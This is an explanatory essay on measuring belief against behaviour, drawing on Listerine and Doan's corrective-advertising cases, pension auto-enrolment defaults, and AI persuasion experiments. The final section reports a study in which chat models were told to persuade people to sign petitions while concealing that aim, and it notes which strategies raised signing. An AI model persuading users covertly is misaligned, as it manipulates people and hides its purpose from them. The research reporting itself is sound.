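The best evidence of public belief came from Warner-Lambert's own market research. In its surveys, known as Product Q, people rated mouthwashes on various qualities. The share who rated Listerine "one of the best" for colds and sore throats rose from 43% in 1963 to 59% in 1971.

This rating is a rough measure of belief. As the FTC pointed out, it leaves out people who rated Listerine only "good" against colds. But it also compares brands, so someone who thought every mouthwash was nearly useless could still have called Listerine one of the best.

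To order a correction, the FTC had to show that the advertisements had played a substantial role in creating or reinforcing a false belief, and that the belief would persist after the advertisements stopped. On the first point, people were about three times as likely to give Listerine the top rating for colds as to give that rating to its leading competitors, which apparently did not advertise themselves as cold remedies. The FTC conceded that this difference did not prove the advertising was responsible, but the difference was consistent with what experts on both sides had said about how advertising maintains a brand's image.

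Warner-Lambert did not run the cold claim in summer, so the surveys could test whether the belief lasted without the advertising. Judge Wright (1977), in *Warner-Lambert Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent*, noted that about 70% of people recalled colds and sore throats as a main theme of Listerine's advertising, and that 64% still did after about six months without the claim. Belief in the claim hardly changed between seasons. Frank Bass, a marketing expert, testified that a belief lasts much longer than the memory of the advertisements that created it. Peter Rossi, another marketing expert, estimated that this belief would decline by at most 5% a year. At that rate, the share of people who held it would fall from 59% to 59 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 35%, after ten years.

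Wright, writing for the appeal court, upheld the FTC's order. He found it peculiar that a company with a large advertising budget would argue that its commercials had no effect on what people believed. Future advertisements had to state that Listerine "will not help prevent colds or sore throats or lessen their severity". The FTC had wanted the sentence to begin "Contrary to prior advertising", but Wright removed those words. He thought they could only draw attention to the correction, which the rules on type size and background noise already did, or humiliate a company that might have acted in good faith.

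The requirement applied until Warner-Lambert had spent about $10 million on Listerine advertising, its average annual budget over the previous decade. If the order had run for a fixed period, the company could have stopped advertising and waited for it to expire. Judge Robb dissented, partly because he thought the court's test would cover almost any advertisement that the FTC had ordered a company to stop.

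The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1978. TIME's *Corrective ads for Listerine* predicted that the company would bury the admission in commercials about bad breath, and the company did insert the admission into one of its existing bad-breath commercials.

### How far the belief fell

Researchers who studied the campaign measured belief and *salience*, which is how much a claim matters to a person's decision to buy. Gurol and Sotnick, for example, had people rate from 1 to 4 how true each claim was and how important it would be to them if true. They multiplied the two ratings to get a score between 1 and 16.

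This score mixes belief with value, as does the most a buyer will pay for a device. A fall from 12 to 9 is a correction if belief dropped from 4 to 3 while importance stayed at 3, but the score would fall by the same amount if importance dropped from 4 to 3 while belief stayed at 3.

In *A Comparison of the Listerine Corrective Advertisement with Specially Designed Corrective Messages*, Armstrong, Gurol and Russ compared their own laboratory experiment with two 1981 surveys of the real campaign, one their own and the other by Michael Mazis.

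| Study | What it measured | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, survey after 18 months | Belief × salience | 21% |
| Mazis, survey | Belief | 11% |
| Mazis, survey | Salience | 6% |
| Laboratory, the real corrective commercial | Belief × salience | 62% |
| Laboratory, correction from a company spokesman | Belief × salience | 73% |
| Laboratory, correction from an FTC spokesman | Belief × salience | 71% |

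The results of the two surveys are more consistent than they seem. If belief fell by 11% and salience by 6%, their product would fall by about 16% (0.89 × 0.94 ≈ 0.84). This is approximate, since the surveys may have used different scales and an average of products is not the product of two averages.

Neither figure measures how much the correction achieved, because the campaign ran nationwide and there was no unexposed group for comparison. Some of the belief would have faded without the correction. At Rossi's maximum rate of 5% a year, it would have fallen by about 7% in 18 months, which is most of the 11% that Mazis found.

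The laboratory results were much stronger, but participants first answered just after watching a deceptive Listerine commercial, and answered again just after watching the correction. They also had to pay attention, whereas Armstrong and colleagues suspected that people at home, who had seen the original commercial many times, did not notice the corrective sentence. Burke Marketing Research, which studied the campaign for the FTC, found that viewers thought the commercials were promoting Listerine and that the correction had not significantly weakened the sales message.

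People's use of mouthwash may have changed more than their beliefs about it. *Marketing's "Scarlet Letter"* (Wilkie, McNeill and Mazis, 1984) reported that people used about 40% less mouthwash for colds and sore throats, although around four in ten Listerine users still used it for these. A small change in belief can produce a large change in behaviour, because someone who is only slightly less sure that gargling works may decide it is no longer worth the trouble.

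Studies also disagree on whether the correction weakened true beliefs. Two experiments in the 1970s found that it made people doubt that Listerine kills germs, and a third in 1980 found no such effect. Gurol and Sotnick tested 108 students and found that belief in several true claims rose. Among students who saw the company spokesman, the average score for the claim that Listerine prevents bad breath rose from 9.4 to 11.1. But the corrective message in their experiment repeated those true claims, so the result does not show that belief in them would hold up after a correction that left them out. Gurol and Sotnick suggest that people closely associate killing germs with fighting colds, which would explain why doubt about one could spread to the other.

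*The Effects of Corrective Advertising on Company Image* (Armstrong, Franke and Russ, 1982) found that the correction also led to a small but significant drop in the company's image over four waves of national telephone surveys.

A later campaign had even less success. After a court ruled that the major US tobacco companies had misled the public for decades, they had to run advertisements correcting what they had said about addiction and second-hand smoke. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Corrective Advertising* (Berry, Burton and colleagues) followed 470 smokers and non-smokers and found that the campaign had not changed either group's beliefs.

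### Isolating the belief an advertisement creates

Surveys of the public measure beliefs from every source, including experience, friends and old advertisements. A *copy test* isolates the effect of a single advertisement on beliefs. In January 1996 the FTC used one to study health claims for food. It recruited about 1,700 people in shopping malls in 12 cities and showed each of 29 test advertisements to 60 of them. The foods were fictitious, so nobody already had beliefs about them. Interviewers began with very general questions and gradually narrowed them to a closed question about the claim of interest.

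The order matters because a closed question can put an idea into someone's head. If an interviewer asks whether an advertisement suggested that a cereal prevents heart disease, some people will say yes even though the thought had not occurred to them. An open question, such as what the advertisement said or implied, avoids suggesting an answer but misses impressions that people don't think to mention. According to HBW Insight, in a later dispute over a Listerine toothpaste commercial, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body rejected a competitor's survey because its questions were leading.

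Researchers correct for guessing by adding a control group and a control claim. Suppose 45% of people who see an advertisement agree that it presents a pill as better than its rivals for back pain. A control group sees the same advertisement without the disputed words, and 20% of them agree. Researchers also ask both groups about a claim that appears in neither version, for example that the pill is safer than its rivals. If 15% of the first group and 10% of the second agree with that, the first group is slightly more likely to say yes to any claim. The effect of the disputed words is (45 − 15) − (20 − 10) = 20 percentage points.

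A copy test of this kind measures what people think an advertisement says. People may understand a claim without believing it, so a researcher measuring belief has to ask them whether the claim is true, as Gurol and Sotnick did. Even then, people answer minutes after the advertisement, and the belief may not last.

### Doan's and the length of a belief

The FTC faced both difficulties in a case about Doan's, an old brand of backache pill. The drug company Ciba-Geigy, which later became part of Novartis, bought the brand in 1987. The company's research showed that consumers thought Doan's was weaker than the leading painkillers, and included a recommendation to present it as more effective. Commissioner Anthony (1999), in *Opinion of the Commission*, describes the first commercial of the campaign that followed. A man bends further after apparently taking Doan's, and a voice-over says the pill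 has an ingredient that Advil, Tylenol and Bayer lack.

The statement about the ingredient was true, but no study had shown that it worked better than the others. In copy tests by a research firm that Ciba had hired, about 30 to 45% of viewers took the advertisements to mean that Doan's was superior. Ciba spent $65 million on the campaign between 1988 and 1996.

In December 1996, six months after the Doan's campaign ended, a mail survey asked people whether particular painkillers were more effective than others for back pain. Among Doan's users, 77% said it was more effective, as did 45% of those who knew the brand but did not use it. An administrative judge had found the advertisements deceptive but refused to order a correction because he doubted the belief would last. A majority of the FTC overruled him and ordered one.

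Commissioner Orson Swindle agreed that the advertisements were deceptive but thought the evidence of lingering belief was far too weak. In his *Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle Concurring in Part and Dissenting in Part*, he pointed out that many people held the same belief about every other painkiller in the survey, although nobody had advertised those specifically for back pain. After adjustments, about 20 to 25% more people believed it about Doan's. The survey had not asked people whether they had seen the advertisements, and the difference could have come from the brand's long history as a backache pill or from its new extra-strength version.

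Swindle also noted that only 1 to 8% of test viewers recalled the superiority claim one to three days after seeing the commercials, and that unit sales had fallen during the first five years of the campaign. The FTC's expert, Michael Mazis, who had also surveyed Listerine's customers, testified that the belief would "go on for years" but gave no rate of decline. Swindle thought a correction made sense only if the belief would last until the order expired, in July 2000 or later.

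The best answer to Swindle's doubts about the cause is a comparison of the 1996 survey with one that Ciba had commissioned before the campaign. Judge Henderson summarises Mazis's analysis in *Novartis Corporation and Novartis Consumer Health, Inc., Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission* (2000). On a seven-point scale, belief that Doan's was more effective had risen by 0.5 to 1.25 points relative to three rival brands, and belief that it had a special ingredient had risen by 0.75 to 1.875 points. The campaign had not mentioned safety, and belief that Doan's was safe had declined roughly in line with the other brands. Safety therefore served as a control claim, which makes it hard to attribute the other changes to a general rise in the brand's reputation.

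If Bass was right that people keep beliefs after forgetting the advertisements behind them, low recall is weaker evidence than Swindle supposed. Falling sales are also inconclusive, because Doan's faced new competitors and might have sold even less without the campaign. Swindle's argument about duration was stronger. A survey taken six months after the last advertisement cannot show what people will believe four years after it, and the Listerine case had at least included numerical forecasts.

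Henderson's court called the evidence "thin and somewhat fragmentary" but upheld the order. Thompson Publishing Group's *D.C. Circuit upholds FTC's corrective advertising order* (2000) put the cost of the corrective campaign at $8 million. However, the order exempted broadcast advertisements of 15 seconds or less, and the Doan's television commercials were that short.

Gupta (2023), in *Correcting Corrective Advertising*, counts only a few corrective advertising orders since 1977, although the FTC brought about 40 advertising and marketing cases in 2022 alone. Under one 2021 settlement, companies that had sold nonexistent phone plans to prisoners' families had to email their customers and post corrections online for two years.

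### Clicks, sales and brand lift

Advertisers have their own reasons to measure a campaign's effects, and the cheapest measure online is the click. Like other actions, a click reveals little about what someone believes, and counting clicks misses anyone who believed the advertisement but did not click.

A sales experiment captures more of a campaign's effect than counting clicks does. The advertiser withholds the campaign from a randomly chosen group and compares that group's purchases with everyone else's. In *Online Ads and Offline Sales*, Lewis and Reiley (2014) did this with 1.6 million customers of a large retailer. The advertisements increased purchases by about 5%, and 78% of the increase came from people who never clicked.

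*Brand-lift* surveys use the same kind of random assignment but ask questions instead of counting purchases. If 24% of people who had the chance to see an advertisement say they would consider the brand, compared with 20% of the control group, the lift is four percentage points. The questions may be about memory, liking or intention to buy, so a lift is not always a change in belief. A question about which brand works best for back pain would measure belief, but a false claim could produce as much lift as a true one.

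Clicks and brand lift can easily diverge. A puzzling headline may attract many clicks from people who learn nothing about the product, while a plain statement of what a pill does may change many minds without giving anyone a reason to click. An advertiser who chose between the two by clicks would pick the headline.

### Information or taste

Economists distinguish *informative* advertising, which tells people what a product is, what it does or where to buy it, from *persuasive* advertising, which makes them want it more without teaching them anything new about it. Both can raise sales. In terms of the buyer example, informative advertising changes the belief and persuasive advertising changes the value.

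Ackerberg (2001), in *Empirically Distinguishing Informative and Prestige Effects of Advertising*, separated these two effects by comparing how people who had and had not already bought a product responded to its advertisements. He used records of households' television viewing and grocery purchases after the launch of a yogurt called Yoplait 150. Someone who has eaten the yogurt already knows that it exists and what it tastes like, so information should mainly affect people who have not tried it, while an appealing image should affect both groups. He found that the advertisements made people who had never bought the yogurt more likely to try it but had little effect on previous buyers, and concluded that the advertisements worked mainly by informing people.

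Ackerberg's method works only if buyers learn what they need to know by using the product. They can judge a yogurt's taste from one spoonful, but Listerine's customers gargled for years without learning that it was useless against colds. An advertisement for a cold remedy could therefore keep changing the beliefs of experienced users, and Ackerberg's test would wrongly count this as an effect on their preferences. The word "informative" may also mislead, because the test does not show whether the information is true.

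### Two legal tests

US law on deceptive advertising centres on what people are likely to believe. According to Anthony, the FTC must show that an advertiser made a claim, that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC need not prove that the advertiser meant to deceive, and Henderson held that Doan's flat market share was no defence. Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act puts more weight on behaviour and its consequences. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An AI system that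 falsely recommended gargling with Listerine to prevent colds could break the American rule even if each buyer lost only the price of a bottle. Under this part of Article 5, a regulator would also have to show that the purchase caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

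## Automatic pension enrolment: did workers change their minds?

An employer can change what workers do without telling them anything new. In the 1990s some US companies began to enrol new employees in the pension plan unless they opted out, and far more of them ended up saving. Economists have since tried to establish whether these workers had come to think better of the plan or had only stayed where their employer put them.

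The *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. In a 401(k), the typical American workplace pension plan, employees contribute a share of their salary and choose which funds to invest in, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Employees who did nothing under the older system saved nothing, but under automatic enrolment they save at a rate and in a fund that their employer has picked.

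### One company, two groups of new employees

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default on 1 April 1998. The default contribution was 3% of pay, all invested in a money market fund, the most cautious option available. Employees who had joined in the previous year became eligible for the plan on the same day, but they had to sign up and choose their own contribution rate and funds.

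After 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of employees who had to sign up were in the plan, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period in April 1998, but this made almost no difference. At the same length of service, about 49% of employees participated, whether or not they had had to wait a year.

The default also affected how people saved. Of the automatically enrolled employees, 61% were contributing exactly 3% of pay, all of it to the money market fund, compared with about 1% of earlier employees. Average contributions among people in the plan fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Much of that fall came from new savers at 3%, but Madrian and Shea estimate that around 12% of employees would have joined anyway at some other rate and were at 3% only because of the default. If non-members count as saving nothing, participation more than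 doubled but average saving rose by only about two fifths, from about 2.7% of pay (0.37 × 7.4) to about 3.8% (0.86 × 4.4).

### Why a worker might stay

A worker may stay in the plan because she takes the default as advice from her employer and concludes that the plan is good. This is the only common explanation in which she stays because her belief about the plan has changed.

She may also find it too much trouble to leave the default. Filling in a form takes minutes, but working out how much to save and where to invest it can take far longer. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found that a cost of about $250 for making a change fits the saving patterns in his data. At that cost, a worker will stay at the default if she thinks it is ideal, but also if she thinks a different rate would be worth $200 more to her.

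Or she may intend to change her contribution but never do it. Economists explain this inertia by *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits. Suppose that changing her contribution takes effort worth 10 and brings a later benefit worth 15, and that she multiplies everything in the future by 0.6. Changing today is worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1 to her. Changing tomorrow seems worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3, because the effort is then in the future too. She decides to do it tomorrow, and the next day she faces the same calculation. All along she believes that the default is wrong for her and that changing it is worth the effort.

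*Loss aversion* could also keep her enrolled. People tend to dislike losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it, so a worker who already has a pension account may value it more than she would have valued the chance to open one. In that case, enrolment has changed how much she values the account without changing what she believes about it.

Madrian and Shea thought most of the rise in participation came from workers who had wanted to save all along but had put off joining. Before the change, participation climbed steadily with time at the company, as one would expect if workers were slowly getting round to it. After the change, those who opted out did so in their first month, and participation then held at around 85%, with no sign of reluctant members gradually leaving. This evidence is suggestive, but a worker who never gets round to leaving looks the same in the records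 as one who is content to stay.

### The default as advice

The advice explanation can be tested more cleanly on employees hired before April 1998, who never had a default and had to pick a fund if they joined the plan. Those who joined after the company introduced automatic enrolment for new hires were much more likely to pick the money market fund than those who had joined earlier. Inertia cannot explain this, because doing nothing would have left them outside the plan. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees had taken the company's choice for new hires as a recommendation. But people who delay joining a pension plan may be less confident investors, who would have preferred a cautious fund anyway.

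In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) tested more directly whether people draw such conclusions, using four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants playing policymakers tended to choose the default that matched their own views, so those willing to donate their organs more often made donation the default. Other participants thought that a policymaker who had made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate.

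A later replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, added a version in which the policymaker set no default, and participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitude. They also saw a default of "not enrolled" as closer to having no default than "enrolled" was. If employees think the same way, they will infer more about the policymaker's attitude from automatic enrolment than from the old sign-up form.

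These experiments measure what people believe about the policymaker, not about the pension. An employee who concludes that her company wants her to save may agree that saving is a good idea. Or she may doubt it but stay enrolled to seem cooperative, which would be compliance in Kelman's sense.

### A default set by lottery

A default cannot serve as advice if everyone knows it was assigned at random. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) uses this idea in an experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Every employee received a savings account linked to their salary, with a default contribution of 5% of salary for half of them and zero for the other half. Roshan also assigned each employee a matching rate of 0%, 25% or 50%, which it paid on their savings if they withdrew no money for six months. In a compulsory training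 session, it told employees that it had assigned both the default and the matching rate at random. They could change their contribution at any time by contacting the personnel office.

The table gives the share of employees who were contributing after two months.

| Employer's match | Default of 0% | Default of 5% | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 |
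| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 |

Averaged over the three levels of matching, the default raised participation by 40 percentage points, which Blumenstock and his coauthors judged roughly equal to the effect of a 50% match. An effect this large, without any implied recommendation, means that defaults can work without being taken as advice. Some employees may have doubted that the lottery was random. In a later survey, 75% said that the matches were random, 14% thought they were not and 11% were unsure. But hardly anyone treated 5% as the right answer. Only six of the 472 employees who could have switched to that rate did so, and most who opted in went straight to the maximum of 10%.

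The researchers then tried to get employees to change their default rates. If employees had simply forgotten about the account, a reminder should have been enough, but only 2.7% of those who received a text message with their current rate and the number to call to change it did so. Fewer than 1% changed their rate after a phone survey about their finances. Among those offered a financial consultation, in which a member of the personnel office would work out what they would save at different rates, 11.5% changed their rate. Of the 54 employees who switched, 47 had asked for help with the calculations.

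Blumenstock and colleagues concluded that the mental effort of making a plan, made worse by present bias, explained much of the default effect. They measured present bias by having employees choose between real payments at different dates. The most present-biased employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to stay at the default than the least present-biased. The relationship is real but weak, and present bias alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in who stayed. The consultation is also hard to interpret, because it both saved employees effort and told them what they stood to gain. Of the 54 who switched, 49 raised their contributions, and some of them may have changed their beliefs about the account.

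### Enrolment screens and a very high default

The layout of an enrolment page can change how much people save, apparently without changing what they think about saving. *Save(d) by Design* (Bhargava, Conell-Price and colleagues, 2018) randomly varied the web page on which 8,565 US employees confirmed their automatic enrolment, chose their own rate or declined. The new page had simpler wording and green, yellow and red buttons, and it displayed more prominently some facts about the plan that employees had already received. In the main trial, it raised the share who chose their own rate from 60% to 69%, and average contributions from 5.4% of pay to about 6.0%.

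In a separate laboratory study of hypothetical enrolment decisions, Bhargava and colleagues found no sign that the design worked by changing beliefs or preferences about saving. This result concerns the design of a page, not the default itself, and people may not engage with hypothetical choices as they do with real ones. The field trials also covered only the roughly one in five employees who went online to make a decision, so they left out the most passive workers, whom a default influences most.

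Workers are much less likely to stay at a default contribution rate when it is high. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a British company that enrolled new employees at 12% of pay. This default was probably a poor choice for most of them, because the company matched only contributions between 12% and 18%, so anyone who stayed at 12% gave up a large amount of pay and got no match. After a year, 25% were still at the default rate, compared with between 33% and 71% after about the same time in earlier studies of plans with a 3% default.

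Yet 66% of the same employees kept the default fund for the whole year, and most of those had changed their contribution rate. Since they had already altered their pension, general inertia is a poor explanation for why they kept the fund. Beshears and his coauthors suggest that employees had some idea of how much they could afford to save but little idea of how to invest it, and relied on the default fund for guidance. The fund may also have suited most of them. The company enrolled people automatically throughout the period studied, so there was no comparison group, and the records don't show which explanation is right.

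If the guidance explanation is correct, a worker can reject the default contribution rate because she has her own view, and accept the default fund in the same plan because she takes it as advice. Her records would show which defaults she kept but not why.

### What remains when the worker leaves

Another way to look for a change of belief is to check whether workers keep saving once the default is removed. If automatic enrolment convinced a worker that saving is worthwhile, she should go on saving in her next job, even if she has to sign up there. Similarly, researchers who study persuasion, including persuasion by AI systems, often check again weeks later to see whether the effect has lasted.

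Choukhmane followed workers from one job to the next. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) reports his finding that workers whom one employer had enrolled automatically were less likely to save in their next job if they had to opt in. There was no such drop if the next employer also enrolled them automatically. This counts against the idea that the default had taught them to save. But they may have felt free to save less because they had already put something aside. That would be a sensible response to having more money, and would be little evidence of their opinion of pensions.

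Choi and colleagues measured how much of the extra saving lasts. They compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after nine US companies introduced automatic policies with about 56,000 hired in the year before. At the four companies that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the estimated effect shrank as they accounted for more factors. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2024) give the steps in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*.

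| What the estimate includes | Rise in the saving rate (percentage points of pay) |
|---|---|
| First year of employment | 2.2 |
| First five years | 1.8 |
| Also matching money lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Also withdrawals | 0.6 |

The first drop occurs because workers who have to sign up themselves gradually do so and raise their contributions. The largest drop comes from withdrawals. Workers who left a company took 42% of the money in their accounts as cash instead of moving it to another pension.

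These withdrawals could have happened even if the savers believed in saving. The law at the time let employers close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the former employee a cheque, so some workers did not choose to withdraw. Among people who left with similar balances, those enrolled automatically were about as likely to cash out as everyone else. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) show in *Present Bias Causes and Then Dissipates Auto-enrollment Savings Effects* that present bias could produce both the saving and the spending. The same worker can put off leaving the plan while she is employed and spend the money once it is easy to reach, without changing her mind about retirement either time.

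Staying in the plan is just as ambiguous. Someone who is still enrolled after ten years may value the plan, may have grown used to living on the rest of her pay, or may not have thought about the plan since her first week. A better test would be to remove the old default, make everyone choose again, and ask them what they believe.

The Afghan experiment came close to this. After six months, Roshan ended the matching payments and required every employee to say whether they wanted to keep contributing. Among those whose default contribution had been zero, 40% said yes, compared with 50% of those whose default had been 5%. Inertia cannot explain this difference, because everyone had to make a choice. The 5% group also rated saving as more important and felt more financially secure, by a little over 0.1 standard deviations on each measure. More of them said they could afford to save (71% against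 64%), but that difference was no longer clearly significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked.

The default probably changed some minds in Afghanistan, but only after it had changed behaviour. People who were saving by default seem to have discovered that they could manage it. Habit could also explain part of the difference, and some people may have wanted their answers to fit what they had been doing. Eighteen months later, the group that had started at 5% still had more in their accounts, but this is weaker evidence than the choice itself, because contributions again continued automatically for anyone who had said yes.

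### What the enrolment rate conceals

Enrolment at the company Madrian and Shea studied rose from 37% to 86%, but neither figure reliably measures how many employees thought the plan worthwhile. Some employees wanted to join but had not done so when enrolment was 37%, and the 86% included people who had never considered the question.

Comparisons between groups would mislead in the same way. Among employees who had to sign up, participation ranged from 13% in the lowest pay band to 68% in the highest. Under automatic enrolment the range narrowed to 80% to 95%, but this doesn't show that low-paid and high-paid workers had come to agree about pensions. Of employees earning less than $20,000, 74% were at the exact default, compared with 30% of those earning between $70,000 and $79,000. Most of the low-paid workers who joined had therefore made no decision that the records could show.

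A company can learn more by making employees choose. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that had required new staff to state by a deadline whether and how much they wanted to contribute, and later switched to ordinary sign-up. Three months after people joined, participation was 28 percentage points higher when they had to decide. Under ordinary sign-up, participation took two and a half years to reach the same level. Requiring an answer did not favour either one, so many of the people who had failed to sign up must have been willing to save.

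### Approval without persuasion

Defenders of automatic enrolment can accept that it changes few beliefs. They argue that most workers already think they should save more, and the default helps them do it. In a 2001 survey at a large US employer, 68% of employees felt they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% followed through. At Roshan in Afghanistan, just one of the 161 employees with a default contribution of zero and no match opted in during the first two pay periods. When Roshan made everyone choose six months later, about a third of the survey participants from that group wanted to contribute, still with no match.

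If most workers would approve of the result when asked, it may not matter that nobody persuaded them. But the timing of the question matters, because a worker who has been in the plan for a year may approve because she has come to see the account as hers, or because she doesn't want to think she has wasted a year's contributions. The 2001 survey avoids this problem because it asked people about their saving before comparing their plans with what they did.

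Wanting to save more is also different from wanting a particular default. Few employees at the company Madrian and Shea studied would have chosen a 3% contribution to a money market fund, and the default lowered the contributions of some who would have saved more. Borrowing can also offset part of the extra saving. Small British employers had to start automatic enrolment on randomly assigned dates, and a study of them found that each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to a worker's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt.

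The defence is weakest for people who stay at a default that does not suit them. At the company with the 12% default, employees still contributing 12% after a year earned about a third less than you would expect from the pay of colleagues who chose their own rates. Low earners who opted out moved further from 12% than high earners did, which suggests that the default suited low earners less well. The low earners who stayed probably did so because they found it harder to make the decision. A company that took their staying as approval would have kept the rate at 12%.

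## Petitions, donations and AI conversations

An AI system can collect more signatures for a petition by persuading people who disagreed with it or by getting people who already agreed to sign. Recent experiments on AI persuasion have measured both people's opinions and their actions, and the conversations that changed opinions most did not always produce the most action.

### Signing a real petition

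*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants first rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. Some then exchanged messages for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

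Everyone then rated their support again and had the chance to sign. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed. Because the second rating came before the signature, people could not have adjusted it to match whether they had signed, in the way that Festinger and Carlsmith's students may have adjusted theirs.

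In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. In the second, which used some newer models and prompts designed to get people to act, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch the money to another charity. In a task where people raised money by clicking a button up to 100 times, they clicked only 2.3 more times, and that effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition.

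Opinions moved less, with support for the petition rising by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. That is about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A demand effect could account for part of a change this small, since mild hints moved behaviour by 0.13 standard deviations in experiments by De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth.

### Facts for opinions, plans for signatures

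If people sign because a conversation has changed their opinion, the conversations that raised support most should also have produced the most extra signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two experiments. Across the 15 conditions of the first, which combined five AI models with three kinds of prompt, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies of the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

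Telling the model to supply facts and evidence about the issue made it more persuasive on opinions but did not increase its effect on petition signing. In the first experiment, a prompt with this instruction raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. The factual prompt raised signing by 12 percentage points, and the random prompts raised it by 13.

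In the second experiment, the factual prompt had the largest effect on support and the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. The other strategies averaged about 20. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A combined prompt, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

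Participants also rated how much they had learned from the conversation. Conditions in which people reported learning more tended to have larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16, again indistinguishable from zero.

The factual prompt still raised signing by 16 points, so these results don't show that information has no effect. But the AI was trying to get a signature in every persuasive conversation and in none of the control conversations. Much of the effect may therefore come from something all the strategies had in common, such as spending seven minutes on the subject with an AI pursuing that goal.

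### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish *persuasion*, which changes what side someone is on, from *mobilization*, which gets people to act on a view they already hold. Hackenburg and colleagues found signs of both when they compared people who initially supported the petition (a rating above 5 out of 7) with everyone else. Effects on support were concentrated among the non-supporters, while effects on signing were concentrated among the supporters. This analysis was exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the main results.

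The split would explain how a conversation could change opinions without adding signatures, or add signatures without changing opinions. Suppose one conversation moves many opponents from 2 to 4 on the scale, which leaves them still too lukewarm to sign. Another changes nobody's opinion but gets a fifth of the supporters to sign when they otherwise never would. A researcher measuring opinions would prefer the first conversation, even though the second would give a campaigner more signatures.

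The same division appears in election campaigns. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Its best estimate was that visits, phone calls and mail from campaigns have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election, although campaigns can get more people to vote. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. A petition to protect trees is more like a ballot measure than a presidential election, which may be why the AI conversations changed some opinions.

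Hackenburg and colleagues tested for a ceiling effect in the seven-point scale and report that it does not explain the split. Such an effect could arise because a supporter who starts at 6 or 7 has little room to move up, so a conversation might strengthen her view without changing her rating much.

A harder problem is that neither experiment measured beliefs as probabilities. Support for a petition is an attitude, and a supporter's decision to sign may also depend on, for example, how likely she thinks the petition is to succeed. If a conversation raised her estimate from 0.1 to 0.3, her support could stay at 7 while her reason for signing became three times as strong. The experiments therefore show that signing can rise without a matching rise in support, but not that it can rise without a change of belief.

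### How much a missing correlation proves

Both correlations are very imprecise because the first experiment has only 15 points and the second only eight. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Pooling the two narrows the interval only to between −0.37 and 0.51. The data are therefore consistent with no relationship or with a moderately strong one.

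The narrow range of the signing effects makes a real correlation harder to see. In the second experiment, the effects on signing ran from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while the effects on support ran from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The signing effects differed by more than chance would predict, with a test statistic of 22.4. If all eight strategies had been equally effective at getting signatures, that statistic would have averaged about 7, so roughly a third of the variation among the estimates was probably noise. This much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.4, even if the researchers had measured the effects on support perfectly. The first experiment had only about 430 people in each condition, which leaves more room for error.

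Noise can also create a correlation where there is none. Both effects in a condition are measured on the same people, so a group that happens to contain more enthusiasts may show both a larger rise in support and more signatures. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) explains that this pulls the estimated relationship between two effects towards the relationship between the two measures among individuals, especially in small experiments. In its example, users who click more may also buy more, even though a more misleading headline increases clicks and reduces purchases.

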